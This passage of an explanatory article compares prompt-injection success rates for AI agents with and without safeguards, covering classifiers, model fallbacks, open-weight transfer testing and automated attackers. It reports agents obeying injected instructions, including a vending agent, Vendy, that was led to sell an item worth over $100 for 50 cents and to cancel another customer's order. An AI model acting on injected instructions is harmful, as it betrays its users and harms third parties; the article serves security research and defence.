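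A developer can change these layers without touching the model. With auto mode on, the same browser attacks succeeded on Opus 4.8 once in 1,290 attempts, or 0.08%, compared with 0.5% under the safeguards in the May card. In an earlier browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, an automated attacker run by Anthropic succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Updating the safeguards therefore cut the product's failure rate by a factor of about five while the weights stayed the same.

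Product limits, by contrast, restrict what an agent can do after an injection has succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the tools its task requires, checking every action against the user's own permissions, and having a person approve payments, data exports and deletions. An agent may still follow an injected instruction to send money, but if payments require approval, the money isn't sent until a person approves it.

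Some products also switch models partway through a run. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable is for general use, while vetted organizations can apply for Mythos, which has looser restrictions on biology and, later, cybersecurity. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, the older Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In one set of prompt injection tests, Opus 4.8 stepped in during about half of the coding runs and 23% of all runs.

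Having Opus 4.8 answer in place of Fable made no visible difference to the results. Attacks succeeded in 1 of the 1,653 runs that Opus 4.8 answered and in 4 of the 5,471 that Fable answered itself. But Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved slightly worse on some measures of alignment with a fallback to Opus 4.8 than without one, because Opus 4.8 was less well aligned. Anthropic still judged the combination safer because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

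### Testing weights and testing products

A downloaded open-weight model comes with none of these layers. Copying them from a closed product wouldn't help much, even if its developer allowed it, because a probe reads one network's internal numbers and another network may arrange the same information differently. Gupta and colleagues give an example of two networks with rotated representations.

Researchers can put other safeguards around an open model. Meta publishes LlamaFirewall, which combines a classifier for incoming text with a second system that audits the agent's behavior. According to VentureBeat, it cut attack success from 17.6% to 1.75% on AgentDojo, a public test with 97 agent tasks. An open model inside LlamaFirewall resembles a closed product more than bare weights do. But the result covers only LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo, and the Claude figures show how much the share of attacks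 that get through can vary even within one company.

Safeguards also make it harder to learn anything from a failed transfer. Suppose a researcher finds 40 attacks on an open model and sends each of them once to a closed product. If the closed model by itself would fail on 31.5% of them, the researcher should expect 12 or 13 successes. If safeguards reduce the rate to 0.5%, the chance of seeing none at all is

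(1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ ≈ 82%.

The researcher would then probably conclude that the attacks don't transfer, although about a third of them still work on the model. Lian and colleagues measured the 0% scores for older suffix methods on GPT-5 through a filtered platform, so those scores are ambiguous in the same way.

Comparisons between companies often mix models alone with deployed products. In the prompt injection benchmark that Gray Swan ran for the Opus 5 card, the Claude models had no additional safeguards. Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services, which Anthropic says may or may not include additional safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% failure rate after fifteen attempts could therefore be for the model alone or for the model with safeguards. If it had safeguards, the model alone may be more vulnerable than that rate suggests.

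Outsiders may soon have fewer chances to test Claude models without safeguards. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, as part of tighter security for more capable models. The results are closer to what users encounter but less useful for studying transfer, because researchers can compare an open-weight proxy only with the whole system, safeguards included.

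News coverage can also blur the distinction between a model alone and a model with its safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero across the 129 environments, but that rate is for Opus 5 with auto mode on. Against the model alone, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, spread over 11 environments. With only 129 environments tested, even the zero is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2% of similar environments.

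### How quickly results go out of date

The underlying models change quickly as well. The cards for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 appeared eight weeks apart and share three tests. The table gives success rates per attempt without safeguards, again with reasoning on:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 40.0% | 31.5% | 3.70% |
| Coding | 2.34% | 7.03% | 0.56% |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 0.46% | 7.14% | 0.54% |

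A browser transfer rate measured on Opus 4.8 in June would have been more than eight times too high for Opus 5 by late July. But newer models aren't always safer. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the failure rate tripled in coding and rose about fifteenfold in screen control. In the browser test, Mythos Preview failed in 5.9% of attempts and its successor, Mythos 5, failed in 29.7%. An old result can therefore overstate or understate a newer model's failure rate, and the result's age isn't enough to tell which.

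OpenAI's models have changed just as unevenly. VentureBeat reports that on OpenAI's test of known attacks through connectors, which link a model to outside services, the robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on Gray Swan's benchmark, at 20.8% and 20.0% after fifteen attempts. But according to TechRepublic, one type of attack that had succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 succeeded less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had strengthened using attacks from GPT-Red, its automated attacker. GPT-5.5's benchmark score would have predicted its successor's almost exactly, but a forecast based on that one type of attack would have been badly wrong in less than a year.

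Rankings within the GPT-5.6 family also depend on the test. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injections, Sol had the highest average failure rate (3.77%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). Gray Swan's benchmark gave the opposite order, with Luna failing more than twice as often as Sol.

Attacks improve too, so a result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. In February 2026, an automated attacker from Gray Swan failed in every attempt to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, as VentureBeat reported. Gray Swan then trained a stronger attacker on several past models, including Opus 4.6, and this attacker produced the 7.03% for Opus 4.8, a newer model. The zero in February reflected the attacker's limits as well as the model's strength.

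The benchmark of attacks chosen because they transfer well changed in a similar way. When Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the chance of breaking Opus 5 within fifteen attempts rose from 2.0% in the July card to 4.8% in the September card. The two tests also differed in their classifiers and fallbacks, so the new attacks may not account for the whole increase. Anthropic reports 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 6.5% for its predecessor, Fable 5, on the new set.

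Research papers can hardly keep up with this pace. Dziemian and colleagues published their replay on Claude Opus 4.5 in March 2026, a month after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. The September figures for Fable 5.1 were current for about ten weeks, until Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version. Researchers can rerun a stored set of attacks on every release to track how the models' resistance to those attacks changes.

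### When the model's own failures still matter

The low rates apply only where the safeguards are running. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, always uses probes, so its users never encounter the setup that produced the 31.5% rate. But VentureBeat notes that companies building their own agents on Opus 4.8 through the API don't get those protections. For them, the failure rate without safeguards is the better starting point, although their tools, permissions and instructions will change it.

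Safeguards also help much less in some settings than in others. When Opus 4.8 controlled a computer's screen, safeguards lowered the attack success rate per attempt only from 7.14% to 5.11%. After 200 attempts on each of 14 tasks, the attacker had succeeded at least once on 7 tasks without safeguards and on 8 with them. The safeguards therefore gave little protection against a persistent attacker. The difference doesn't show that they did harm, because Anthropic traces it to one task where a single attempt out of 200 succeeded.

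In coding, safeguards also helped less when the attacker could keep trying. They cut the success rate per attempt on Opus 4.8 by about 70%, from 7.03% to 2.09%, but the attacker still succeeded in 15 of the 40 scenarios within 200 attempts, compared with 23 without safeguards. Attacks on Mythos 5 rarely succeeded even without probes, and adding them barely changed the rate per attempt (0.45% without them and 0.41% with them). Anthropic calls 200 attempts against known test scenarios a deliberately generous assumption for the attacker, since a real attacker usually doesn't know the exact setup and risks detection with each try. However, an injection on a public web page can reach many users' agents without further effort from the attacker.

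Developers also have to limit false alarms, because a safeguard that blocks too many legitimate web pages or actions makes the product less useful. Anthropic accepted slightly worse coding results with safeguards on for Opus 4.8 than for Opus 4.7, partly because it preferred the new balance between security and false alarms. In its card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic described breaking its cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

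A model's mistake can cause a real loss when the deployed agent has weak limits. OpenAI let GPT-Red attack Vendy, an agent that ran a vending machine in one of its offices. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red got Vendy to offer an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents and to cancel another customer's order. A rule requiring human approval for large discounts could have stopped the sale even if the model had agreed to it. If a test on an open model showed that it tends to accept unauthorized price changes, developers of products without such a rule would have a good reason to add one.
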